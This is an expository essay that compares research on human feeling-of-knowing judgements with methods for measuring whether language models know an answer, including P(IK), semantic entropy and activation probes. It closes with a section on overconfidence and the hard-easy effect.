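*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) introduced a way to test whether the feeling of knowing is accurate. People first try to recall the answers to a set of questions. For each answer they can't recall, they judge whether they would recognize it. They then take a multiple-choice test on the same questions. For example, a person who can't name the largest planet in the solar system says whether she thinks she knows it, and later tries to pick it from Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter.

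Someone who remembers nothing would still get a quarter of such questions right by guessing, so the test is whether people do better on questions where they felt they knew the answer than on those where they felt they didn't. Hart ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, and concluded that the feeling was a relatively accurate guide to what was in memory.

Those samples are small, but many later studies had similar results. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) found that the feeling also predicts how well people relearn answers they have failed to recall. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, describes the standard finding as accuracy above chance but far from perfect.

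His own first experiment gives an idea of how far above chance. Researchers in this field often use a measure called gamma, which compares pairs of one item that a person later recognized and one that she didn't. A pair is in the right order if she had the stronger feeling about the item she recognized, and tied pairs don't count:

gamma = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (pairs in the right order + pairs in the wrong order)

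A gamma of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without ties, gamma equals 2 × AUROC − 1. Koriat's 30 students averaged 0.55, so about 78% of the pairs were in the right order. Unlike Hart, Koriat also asked for judgements on items the students had just recalled in full. Those are probably easier to judge, so the figure for unrecalled items alone may be lower.

People also act on the feeling that they know something. Nelson and colleagues found that people searched their memories longer before giving up when they felt they knew the answer. This held for questions they left blank, but the relationship disappeared or reversed for questions they answered incorrectly.

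### Direct access to the stored answer

Hart thought that people have a monitor that detects whether an answer is in memory, separately from any attempt to retrieve it. Koriat compares this to the directory on a computer disk, which shows that a file exists without anyone having to open it. Such a monitor would help people with unreliable memories by saving them from searching for things they never learned and from relearning things they already know. It would also be a simple explanation for why the feeling of knowing is accurate.

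Some of the best evidence for direct access comes from a 1987 experiment by Yaniv and Meyer. People rated how strongly they felt they knew certain words, and later decided whether strings of letters were words. They did better on words that had given them a strong feeling of knowing. Connor, Balota and Neely (1992) repeated the experiment in *On the Relation Between Feeling of Knowing and Lexical Decision* and got the same result. One explanation is that the memory of the word had stayed active, too weakly for recall but strongly enough to produce the feeling and help with the later task.

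Connor and colleagues considered topic familiarity as another explanation. Someone who has read a lot about sailing may expect to know a sailing term and may also quickly recognize it as a word. Both would be true even if he could not detect that particular term in his memory.

The same problem affects Hart's results. A baseball fan who can't recall a player's name may have a trace of the name in memory, or he may only know that he usually knows such names. Either would make his predictions better than chance, so accuracy alone is weak evidence for a monitor. A more informative test is to change something other than the stored answer and see whether the feeling of knowing changes too.

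### Familiar questions

*The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Lynne Reder made general-knowledge questions more familiar. She had people judge how common various words were, and then used some of these words in the questions. People became more inclined to say that they would know the answers, but their ability to recall or recognize the answers did not improve correspondingly. Reder concluded that people judge whether they know an answer by how familiar the question is, an explanation now called cue familiarity.

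Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, tested this with an arithmetic game. Players saw problems such as 25 + 39 and had 850 milliseconds to decide whether they knew the answer or would have to calculate it. Most people can't do the sum that quickly. Some problems came up many times, so players could learn their answers by heart. Reder and Ritter then mixed in new problems that reused numbers from the repeated ones, such as 25 + 46 or 25 × 39.

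The players had never seen these problems in the game, so they had no answers from it to retrieve. But the more often they had seen a problem's parts, the more often they said they knew its answer. If they had judged by detecting stored answers, they should have chosen to calculate instead. Reder and Ritter concluded that an early feeling of knowing does not come simply from retrieving the answer early. In a later experiment by Schunn, Reder and colleagues, players repeatedly saw some problems without enough time to find the answers, and they also became more likely to say they knew those answers.

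To test whether people use the stored answer as well as the question, Schwartz and Metcalfe varied the two separately in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*. People learned pairs of words, in which the first word would later serve as the question and the second as the answer. Some had to come up with the second word themselves instead of reading it, which made them better at recalling it later but had no effect on their feeling of knowing. Half of the first words had already appeared in a task about how pleasant words are, and this earlier exposure strengthened the feeling of knowing without affecting recall.

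This is close to the opposite of what direct access predicts. The result was less clear in another of their experiments, which used general-knowledge questions, because showing people the answer after they had failed to recall it also strengthened the feeling. Koriat and Levy-Sadot review several such studies and say that exposure to the answer generally has no effect.

According to one theory, people feel that they know an answer because the question is familiar. According to another, the feeling comes from possible answers coming to mind. It can be hard to tell which is responsible. In a 1985 study by Brown and Bradley, people who had just seen the names of other cities in a US state had a stronger feeling that they would recognize its capital. The names may have made the state seem more familiar, or they may have come to mind as possible answers.

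### How much comes to mind

Koriat proposed in his accessibility model that people judge whether they know something by trying to remember it and noticing how much comes to mind. Someone trying to recall a name, for example, may think of its first letter, a rhyme, a similar name, or the occasion on which they learned it. People often can't tell whether these fragments are right, so they rely on how many there are and how easily they come. Wrong fragments should therefore also strengthen the feeling of knowing.

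Earlier experiments had not tested this. In one from 1973, people memorized three letters and later had to report three, guessing if necessary. Those who got more letters right had a stronger feeling of knowing. But Koriat points out that explaining the feeling by the number of correct letters is circular, because one still has to explain how people know which letters are right.

Koriat instead let people report only the letters they thought they remembered. In each of 40 trials, his 30 students saw a string of four consonants for one second and then named the ink colours of words for 18 seconds. They then reported the letters, rated from 0 to 100 their chance of recognizing the string, and tried to pick it out from eight strings.

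| Letters reported, right or wrong | Mean feeling of knowing | Strings recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12% |
| 1 | 21 | 53% |
| 2 | 40 | 51% |
| 3 | 64 | 70% |
| 4 | 88 | 90% |

Students who reported no letters did no better than the 12.5% expected from guessing, though only ten students ever reported none. To separate the effects of right and wrong letters, Koriat compared trials with the same number of right letters. When there were more wrong letters, the feeling of knowing was stronger in 19 of 20 comparisons, but recognition was worse in 15 of the 20. On two trials, students reported the whole previous string, so every letter was wrong, and their ratings averaged 90.

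The feeling predicted recognition even though wrong letters strengthen it, because 89% of the letters that the students reported were right. A student who remembered more letters usually remembered more of the right ones. The number of letters reported predicted recognition with a gamma of 0.58, slightly better than the 0.55 for the feeling itself, so the feeling's accuracy in this task can be explained without a monitor.

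The rules of the experiment probably raised the 89%. Students earned a point for each right letter but lost all their points for that trial if they reported a single wrong one, so they had a strong reason to leave out letters they doubted. The wrong letters they did report were presumably ones they thought were right, which makes it less clear that wrong fragments in general strengthen the feeling of knowing as much as right ones. Koriat thinks right information comes to mind more easily, which would give people an indirect clue to its accuracy. According to *The relationship between feelings-of-knowing and partial knowledge for general knowledge questions* (2016), earlier studies disagreed about whether the accuracy of fragments matters.

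If people judge whether they know an answer by what comes to mind, as the accessibility model holds, their feeling of knowing should mislead them on questions that bring wrong answers to mind. For example, many people think of Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, tested this with general-knowledge questions, many of them chosen because they tend to attract wrong answers. A stronger feeling of knowing went with better recognition of the correct answer when most of the answers people gave to a question were right, but with unchanged or worse recognition when most were wrong.

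This is hard to reconcile with direct access. A monitor that detected "Canberra" in memory should not be affected by how easily Sydney comes to mind. A defender could reply that stronger cues sometimes override the monitor. That would be hard to refute, but it would leave little that we need a monitor to explain.

Later work on newly learned word pairs fits the accessibility model. People often memorize such a pair by forming a mental image or a sentence that links the words, and some remember the image when they can't recall the word. When researchers controlled for how well people remembered these strategies, the feeling of knowing predicted recognition less well, so part of its accuracy had come from remembering the strategies. Experiments with alcohol fit the model less well, because drunk people recall less but their feelings of knowing don't change. If the feeling depends on what comes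 to mind, it should weaken too, unless alcohol leaves fragments and wrong answers as accessible as before.

### Familiarity first, then a search

Koriat and Levy-Sadot think that people use both familiarity and accessibility, usually in that order. If a question seems unfamiliar, people hardly search their memories, so the number of possible answers they could have thought of makes little difference. If it seems familiar, they search, and whatever comes to mind adds to the feeling that they know the answer.

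Two questions put to Israeli participants show how judging by familiarity can succeed or fail. One was which US state contains the College of William and Mary. The name meant little to the participants, so on this account they barely searched their memory. Nobody offered an answer, and they felt that they didn't know it. Judging by familiarity was quick and correct in this case.

The other question asked which state contains Yale University. Again nobody knew, but Yale is famous, and 42% of participants gave a wrong answer, naming nine different states. Even those who gave no answer put their chance of recognizing the right state at 45%, but only 8% recognized it. They had heard of Yale many times without learning where it is, and the states that came to mind made them more confident. Both questions asked for a US state, so the number of possible answers was the same.

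To test the idea more systematically, Koriat and Levy-Sadot wrote questions in sets of four. One set asked who composed the music for *Swan Lake* and who choreographed it, and asked the same about a little-known ballet, *The Legend of Joseph*. *Swan Lake* is the more familiar work, and people can name more composers than choreographers. The accessibility model predicts that being able to name many composers will make people more confident. If people were instead reasoning about their chances, it might make them less confident, because they would have more names to choose from.

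Forty students rated their chance of recognizing each answer among four options. Their average rating was 49% for familiar subjects and 33% for unfamiliar ones. It was 45% when many candidates were available and 38% when few were, and this difference was much larger for familiar subjects. They recognized only 28% of the answers, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. The pattern was the same in eight sets of questions that no student had answered correctly, so they probably weren't detecting the answers in memory.

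The evidence on timing is weaker. In a second experiment, 60 students decided whether to bet on their ability to choose the right answer to each question. Half had to decide at once and half after ten seconds. Koriat and Levy-Sadot expected quick decisions to depend mainly on familiarity, since there would be little time for candidates to come to mind. But even the quick group bet more often when there were many candidates (48% of the time, against 35%). The number of candidates made a bigger difference for familiar subjects only in the delayed group, but this difference between the groups was not reliable. Some candidates may come to mind automatically, before any deliberate search. The quick group also took just over two seconds on average, which may have been long enough to begin a deliberate search.

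The students were no more likely to be right on the questions they had bet on than on the others. But the questions were very hard, and the wrong option was always the one that the most people had chosen in the first experiment. With ordinary questions, the same way of judging would probably have worked better.

### Knowing that one does not know

People can often say "I don't know" almost at once. Someone asked for the phone number of a stranger in Lima doesn't search through every number they have ever learned. Glucksberg and McCloskey (1981) explained such answers with a two-stage model, in which people first check whether they have any relevant information. If they find none, they can quickly say that they don't know. If they find some, they have to examine it for the answer, and may still conclude, more slowly, that they don't know.

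The model implies that knowing a little about a subject can make it harder to recognize one's ignorance. Koriat and Levy-Sadot report evidence for this from Glucksberg and McCloskey and from *Knowing That You Don't Know* (Klin, Guzmán and Levine, 1997), which extended Glucksberg and McCloskey's work to stories. When researchers made unanswered questions more familiar, people took longer to say they didn't know and more often claimed knowledge they lacked.

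This is a reason to treat knowing that one doesn't know as a separate judgement rather than just a very weak feeling of knowing. Of two people who can't answer a question, one may find nothing relevant in memory while the other finds a great deal and has to reject it. Brain imaging gives some support to the distinction. Activity in the right ventral prefrontal cortex and the insula seems to be specific to knowing that one doesn't know, and this judgement seems to depend more on the familiarity of the question than the feeling of knowing does. Brain activity is only indirect evidence, since the same region can contribute to many kinds of judgement.

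Glucksberg and McCloskey's model also fits the results for the preschoolers, who recognized that they didn't know what was in a box except when they had seen two toys, either of which might be inside. The Israeli participants may have made a similar mistake about Yale.

People can sometimes infer that something never happened from the fact that they don't remember it. In one interview, a man said he was certain that he had never shaken hands with Richard Nixon. His inference depended on a belief about his own memory, that he wouldn't have forgotten such an event. The same reasoning would not work for a handshake with a dentist from Ohio, which he could have forgotten.

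People seem to be better at recognizing their ignorance of facts than some other kinds of uncertainty. A set of studies from 2012 tested people more than once and let them put doubtful items in a "don't know" category. The option made their answers to factual questions more consistent over time, but not their answers to questions about concepts or their own identity. People may have had less idea which of those answers they would later change.

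## How language models judge whether they know something

People can feel that they know an answer before they find it, and doubt an answer after they give it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) measured a rough counterpart of each in language models. P(IK) is the probability that "I know" the answer, which the model estimates from the question alone. P(True) is the probability the model gives that one of its own answers is right.

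The models came from the AI company Anthropic and had between 800 million and 52 billion adjustable numbers. Most of the experiments used versions that had not been fine-tuned into assistants. These models are now outdated, but later researchers have kept both ideas.

### P(True) and the marking of one's own answers

To obtain P(True), Kadavath and colleagues first had a model answer a question. They then showed it the question again with its answer underneath, labelled as a proposed answer, and asked whether this was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigned to "(A)". The prompt did not indicate that the model had written the answer itself.

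Without examples, the models gave most answers a probability of being correct, P(True), close to 50%. When the prompt contained 20 examples of answers with the correct verdict, P(True) became reasonably well calibrated, though the examples did less to help it separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Showing the model five of its answers to the same question before asking about one of them also helped, especially when the answers were short. Seeing several answers gives the model some evidence of whether they agree.

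P(True) improved with model size on almost every task, from trivia to programming. Answers that a model gave more than a 50% chance of being true were right more often than its answers overall, and this gap grew with size. Kadavath and colleagues conclude that as models grow, they improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. Each model was checking its own answers, and those of larger models were harder to check. Models of every size were better at judging small models' answers, presumably because small models make cruder mistakes.

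### P(IK) and unfamiliar kinds of question

P(IK) required special training. For each question in a large trivia set, the model produced 30 answers at a temperature of 1. If 20 were right, for example, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". Kadavath and colleagues then added an output to the network and trained the whole network to predict the label from the question.

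P(IK) is therefore an estimate of how often the model would answer correctly, which is slightly different from whether it knows the answer. Owain Evans, another researcher, suggested the example of naming a composite number (a product of two smaller whole numbers) between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three-quarters of the time.

After training on trivia, the largest model also had to predict its success on other kinds of question. The table gives the AUROC for that model and for a version also trained on arithmetic, story completion and programming. Neither version had trained on the word problems.

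| Kind of question | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python programming | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The trivia-trained model did better than chance on every new kind of question, though the results varied a lot, and larger models generally discriminated better than smaller ones. Arithmetic may have been easy to judge because sums with longer numbers are visibly harder. If so, a model can estimate P(IK) accurately by recognising hard questions, without using any information specific to itself. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and found only small signs that P(IK) was specific to the model that produced it.

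The trivia-trained model's calibration carried over to new kinds of question less well than its discrimination. The model was mostly underconfident on them, and on story completion it gave low probabilities throughout. A program that relied on these probabilities would have made the model abstain on many questions it could answer. Training on four kinds of question fixed the underconfidence on story completion, but on word problems the model went from underconfident to overconfident.

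P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although it was trained on bare questions. This is appropriate because help changes what a model can solve. The largest model's P(IK) was 18% when the question was which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%. On word problems, good hints raised P(IK) more than misleading ones did, and hints from a different problem lowered it.

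### Token probabilities and semantic entropy

P(True) takes a second question and P(IK) takes extra training. Token probabilities, which Cacioli used as a measure of confidence, are cheaper, because the network computes them anyway. They also show how undecided the network was at each token, which researchers measure by their entropy:

token entropy = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

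The entropy of a language model's next-token probabilities is zero when one token is certain and high when many are about equally likely. But entropy can be high even when the content of an answer is settled, because the model could phrase it in several ways. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains that token probabilities mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about content.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a way to separate them. One puts the same question to the model several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, the probability of a group is simply its share of the answers:

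semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) log p(group)

Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, one about the author of *Frankenstein* and one about the birth year of an obscure poet.

| Times given | Who wrote *Frankenstein*? | When was the poet born? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Mary Shelley | 1831 |
| 3 | Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley | 1833 |
| 2 | It was Mary Shelley. | 1838 |

If every wording counts as a separate answer, both questions have the same entropy: −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 1.03, using natural logarithms. When grouped by meaning, the *Frankenstein* answers form one group, so their semantic entropy is 0. The three birth years remain separate, so the semantic entropy for the poet is still 1.03. *HalluScan* divides semantic entropy by its maximum for ten answers, log 10 = 2.30, which gives scores of 0 and 0.45.

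The grouping usually relies on a second model, which checks whether two answers imply each other. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), for example, used GPT-4.1. The second model's mistakes can change the score. A strict model might also separate "in Paris" from "in Paris, near the river", because the first doesn't imply the second.

### When the measures disagree

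Semantic entropy measures whether a model's answers agree, and answers can agree but still be wrong. A model that always answered "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia would have a semantic entropy of 0. *HalluScan* says that low entropy suggests factual grounding, but here it would only show that the model consistently made the same mistake. P(True) is more likely to expose such an error because the model has to judge whether the answer is true, but it would also fail if the model firmly believed the wrong answer.

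Semantic entropy fails in the opposite way on questions with many good answers. If a model is asked for a composite number and names a different one each time, its semantic entropy is high although all its answers are right. P(IK) would correctly be high.

Students in Koriat and Levy-Sadot's study were more confident about questions for which many candidate answers were available. Under semantic entropy, many competing answers are instead a sign of ignorance, which seems the better rule for questions with a single right answer.

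Semantic entropy also takes more computation than the other measures, because the model has to answer each question several times. When a developer doesn't reveal a model's token probabilities, researchers can run its answer through an open model and use that model's probabilities instead. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this measures the open model's uncertainty rather than the original model's. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) calls semantic entropy unreliable by itself, because small changes to a model can change the probabilities of whole answers a lot.

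Fine-tuning can also distort token probabilities. When Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models trained with rewards, the models looked very poorly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which spreads probability more evenly over the options, largely fixed this on three tests. Changing the temperature does not change which options are more probable than others, so the problem was mainly the scale of the probabilities rather than their ranking.

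Anyone can ask a model to state its confidence, because this doesn't require access to its probabilities. But the model can produce a plausible percentage without using any of the signals above. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier comparisons in which different ways of asking for confidence gave inconsistent results, and says there is no consensus on how well these methods work.

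### Known and unknown names inside the network

Researchers can also look for a judgement of knowledge in a model's activations, without asking the model. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do I Know This Entity?*, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large set. Researchers call these patterns features and can often tell what kind of text activates each one.

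Ferrando and colleagues asked small open models, mainly versions of Google's Gemma 2, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They left out the cases in between. For all four types of name, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, a known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while an unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

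To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed their strength while the assistant version of a model answered questions. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smallest Gemma 2 model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also declined a question about a famous player. The model declined far fewer questions when they edited the network so that it could no longer produce this feature. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one example the model invented an answer to a question it had previously declined, about a made-up player called Wilson Brown.

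The larger Gemma 2 model and a Llama model showed similar but weaker effects. The changes were also about twice the normal size of the activations at that point in the network. The experiment is good evidence that the features can make a model decline or answer, but weaker evidence of how much they contribute in ordinary use.

Ferrando and colleagues had found these features in the model before fine-tuning, when it had not yet learned to decline questions as an assistant does. They interpret this to mean that fine-tuning put an existing mechanism to a new use. In Nelson and Narens's terms, learning to predict text had already produced something that could serve for monitoring, and fine-tuning connected it to control.

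The features were less closely connected to what the model said about its own knowledge. When asked "Are you sure you know" a certain player or film, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and changing the features shifted its answer only a little. A model can therefore have a usable signal of its own ignorance that hardly affects its answer to a direct question. Lindsey (2026) also notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that models sometimes claim knowledge they lack or deny knowledge they have.

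Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors when the model answers a question instead of declining. The best one in a small Gemma assistant had an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The feature therefore seems to represent that something is unknown, regardless of who doesn't know it. A model can still make good use of such a feature to judge its own knowledge, even if the feature isn't specifically about the model.

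### How a familiar name leads to a false answer

In 2025, researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In conversations with a user, features that lead the model to say it can't answer seem to be active by default, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it says that it can't find a record of him, because nothing suppresses the default features.

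Strengthening the known-answer features made the model name an apparently random sport for Batkin. Weakening them for Jordan sometimes made it use words that suggested uncertainty. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was expected to make the model decline the question about Jordan, but it was not enough. The interventions that worked had to be strong, so the features are probably only part of the mechanism.

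The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. When asked the same about a less famous researcher, it said it couldn't name one with confidence. Some of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer.

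In this case the model seems to have judged its knowledge by whether it recognised Karpathy. Recognition is good evidence that it knows something about him, but poor evidence that it can name one of his papers. Familiarity misled the Israeli participants about Yale in a similar way. The errors are similar, but this doesn't show that people and models make them by the same process. One traced example also can't show how many of a model's false answers begin this way.

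### Predicting success from the question alone

Known-name features depend on the question containing a name. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues looked for a more general signal, in six open models with between 7 and 70 billion adjustable numbers. They recorded a model's activations at the last token of a trivia question, before it had written anything, and then checked its answer. Their probe is very simple. One averages the activations for the questions the model got right, does the same for those it got wrong, and takes the line from one average to the other:

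w = mean activations before right answers − mean activations before wrong answers

score = (h − m) · w / |w|

Here h stands for the activations on a new question and m for the midpoint between the two averages. The score is the question's position along the line, and a higher score predicts a right answer.

The signal is weak in the network's first layers and stops improving about halfway through. As few as 160 questions were enough to train a fairly good probe. Some models answered "I don't know" without being told they could, and they tended to do so on questions with low scores.

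Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with predictors that saw only the text of the question. On new trivia questions, one of the text-based predictors was slightly better than the probe. On other subjects, the probe was better than the best alternative, by these margins in AUROC:

| New kind of question | Probe's lead |
|---|---|
| Birth years of notable people | 0.10 to 0.22 |
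| Which country a city is in | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Simple sums | 0.28 to 0.39 |

The text-based predictors had probably learned which trivia topics the model was bad at, which helps little with questions about Olympic medals. The probe had picked up something that applied more widely. That information may not be private to the model, since an outside predictor with better training might match the probe.

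The probe's AUROC was close to chance on the school maths word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the network may represent factual and arithmetic correctness separately. But the probe did well on simple sums, and Kadavath and colleagues had similarly found that P(IK) trained on trivia did far better on arithmetic than on word problems. The more important difference may be between questions that a model can answer in one step and those that need several, because much of what determines whether a long solution succeeds happens only after the model starts working on it.

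### Probes trained on maths and code

A probe can do better on such problems if its training includes them. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on maths problems and reached an AUROC of 0.84 for one small maths model and 0.79 for a larger one. So the activations before a solution contain information about whether it will succeed, and probes trained on trivia failed on word problems at least partly because what they had learned didn't carry over.

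That information became harder to read as the model reasoned for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort, taking its most common answer out of five:

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 |

A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at high effort, and Lugoloobi and colleagues infer that the information is still there in a more complicated form. The evidence is mixed. The flexible probe reached only 0.67 at medium effort, and it did much worse than the simple one in a related test on competition problems. With 92% of problems solved, there are also few failures to learn from. Another possible explanation is that when the model reasons for longer, more of the outcome is decided after the probe takes its reading.

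The competition problems came with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes on the same activations could rank problems by difficulty for students with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but by the model's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. The activations evidently represent how hard a problem is for people more clearly than whether the model will solve it. Still, probes for the model's own success predicted its failures better than the student ratings did, so difficulty for the model is not the same as difficulty for students.

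Some high scores for probes are less impressive than they look. On programming tasks, the probe for a small coding model had an AUROC of 0.91, but a predictor that used only the words of the task reached 0.86. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports 0.88 for a probe on 444 tasks from the same benchmark and compares it with 0.66 for a predictor that used only prompt length. Length is a much easier baseline to beat than wording, because it carries little information about what a task requires.

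Probes can be useful even when the model does not use the signal itself. Lugoloobi and colleagues had an outside program send each problem to one of several models, based on probes' predictions from the models' activations. On one maths benchmark, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

### AwarenessBench asks in a separate conversation

Probes need access to a model's activations, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. AwarenessBench, by Li and colleagues, instead tests what models say, using 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond and 255 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, all of them very hard. In its Knowledge Boundary task, the model first answers a question. In a separate conversation, it sees the question again and replies "yes" or "no" when asked whether it can answer correctly. Li and colleagues repeat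 this five times per question.

Park and colleagues separated the two questions in the same way. But a reasoning model could work through the whole problem in the second conversation before replying "yes" or "no", so the task may measure its confidence after an attempt as much as before one.

The score is the share of cases in which the reply matches the result. This measure has the weakness that Park and colleagues corrected for with Gemini. On questions this hard, a model can score well by always saying "no". It is also unclear why Li and colleagues list the random baseline as 20.2%, since a model that answered by tossing a coin would match the result half the time. Beating their baseline is therefore no evidence of self-knowledge.

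Li and colleagues tested 18 models. Overall scores, which average this task with 14 others, ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, followed by DeepSeek-R1 (64.2) and the reasoning version of GPT-5 (63.6). Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the only model to score above 50 on every task. The newest models tested date from 2025 and already have successors.

Li and colleagues also gave 153 of the benchmark's questions to 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers. Even the lowest-scoring group beat the median model by 18.1% on metacognition and by 50.6% on self-awareness. The second figure doesn't show how much better people know the limits of their knowledge, because an unknown part of it comes from their ability to recognise their own writing. Li and colleagues fixed the human score on that task at 100% after a pilot test. They left out two of the other three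 self-awareness tasks as unsuitable for people, so Knowledge Boundary was the only one on which they measured a difference between people and models.

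## Overconfidence in people and in models

A reasoner can rank its answers well and still expect too many of them to be right. Psychologists call this overconfidence, but they have also used the word for two other mistakes. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy give each of the three its own name. A student who thinks he got five quiz questions right when he got three is showing overestimation. A student who thinks she came top of the class when half the class beat her is showing overplacement. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. For example, when people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer to a question, such as the length of the Nile, the range contains it less than half the time.

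Overestimation and overprecision can occur separately. A student who is certain that she failed an exam, and then learns that she passed, was too sure of her belief but underestimated her score. However, the most common kind of experiment can't distinguish the two. Participants answer questions such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and say how likely they are to be right. Someone who says 90% but is right on 70% of such questions overestimates her performance and is also too sure of her answers. The usual overconfidence score, mean confidence minus accuracy, therefore measures a mixture of the two.

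### Easy quizzes and hard quizzes

To measure all three mistakes at once, Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each: six easy, six medium and six hard. Before and after each quiz, the students estimated the probability of each possible score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned more money if their estimates were accurate. The table uses the estimates they made after each quiz, before they saw the right answers.

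| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

Overplacement here is the margin by which students thought they had beaten the other participant, minus the actual margin. On hard quizzes, students overestimated their own scores but ranked themselves too low. On easy quizzes, they did the opposite. Whether they were overconfident therefore depends on the quiz's difficulty and on the definition of overconfidence. People also rank themselves too low at some skills outside trivia, since most rate themselves below the median at juggling and riding a unicycle.

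The students were too sure of their estimates at every level of difficulty, so overprecision didn't reverse. For each estimate, Moore and Healy took the range of scores to which the student gave a total probability closest to 90%. The average total was 90.5%, but the ranges contained the actual score only 73.1% of the time. The students were much less overconfident after taking the quiz, when the ranges contained the score 85.6% of the time, than before it, when the figure was 55.1%.

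Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have imperfect information about their own performance and even worse information about other people's. Someone who comes out of a quiz with an impression of how she did should allow for the impression being wrong, so her estimate should fall between it and the score she expected beforehand:

estimated score = w × score expected beforehand + (1 − w) × impression of the score

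The weight w on her expected score is between 0 and 1, and it is larger when her impression is less reliable. Suppose she expected a score of 5, and w is 0.2 for her own score and 0.6 for other people's. After a hard quiz on which everyone got 1, she estimates her own score at 1.8 and theirs at 3.4, so she overestimates herself and thinks she did worse than the others. After an easy quiz on which everyone got 9, her estimates are 8.2 and 6.6, so she underestimates herself and thinks she did better than the others.

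A sensible person with the same information would make these errors. That may be why the students did not get steadily better at estimating their scores over the 18 rounds, even though they saw their real scores after every quiz. Moore and Healy admit that the theory doesn't explain overprecision.

### How noise produces the hard-easy effect

In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported that people show a similar pattern, called the hard-easy effect. They are overconfident on difficult questions and underconfident on easy ones. Even a perfectly calibrated person will show this effect if her sense of difficulty is sometimes wrong, so the effect is not enough to conclude that people are bad at adjusting their confidence to difficulty.

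Suppose she answers 100 true-or-false questions. She gets all 50 easy ones right, but she can only guess on the 50 hard ones, so she gets half of those right. She correctly senses whether a question is easy or hard for 80% of each kind.

| | Feel easy to her | Feel hard to her | Her mean confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy questions | 40 | 10 | 84% | 100% |
| 50 hard questions | 10 | 40 | 66% | 50% |

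Suppose a person answers 100 questions, of which 50 feel easy to her and 50 feel hard. Of the 50 that feel easy, 40 really are easy and 10 are hard. She gets all 40 of the easy ones and 5 of the hard ones right, and she states 90% confidence in each of the 50 answers. Of the 50 that feel hard, she gets 30 right, and she states 60% confidence in each. Her calibration is perfect, and her mean confidence of 75% equals her accuracy. Yet a researcher who sorts the questions by their real difficulty will find her overconfident by 16 percentage points on the hard ones and underconfident by 16 on the easy ones.

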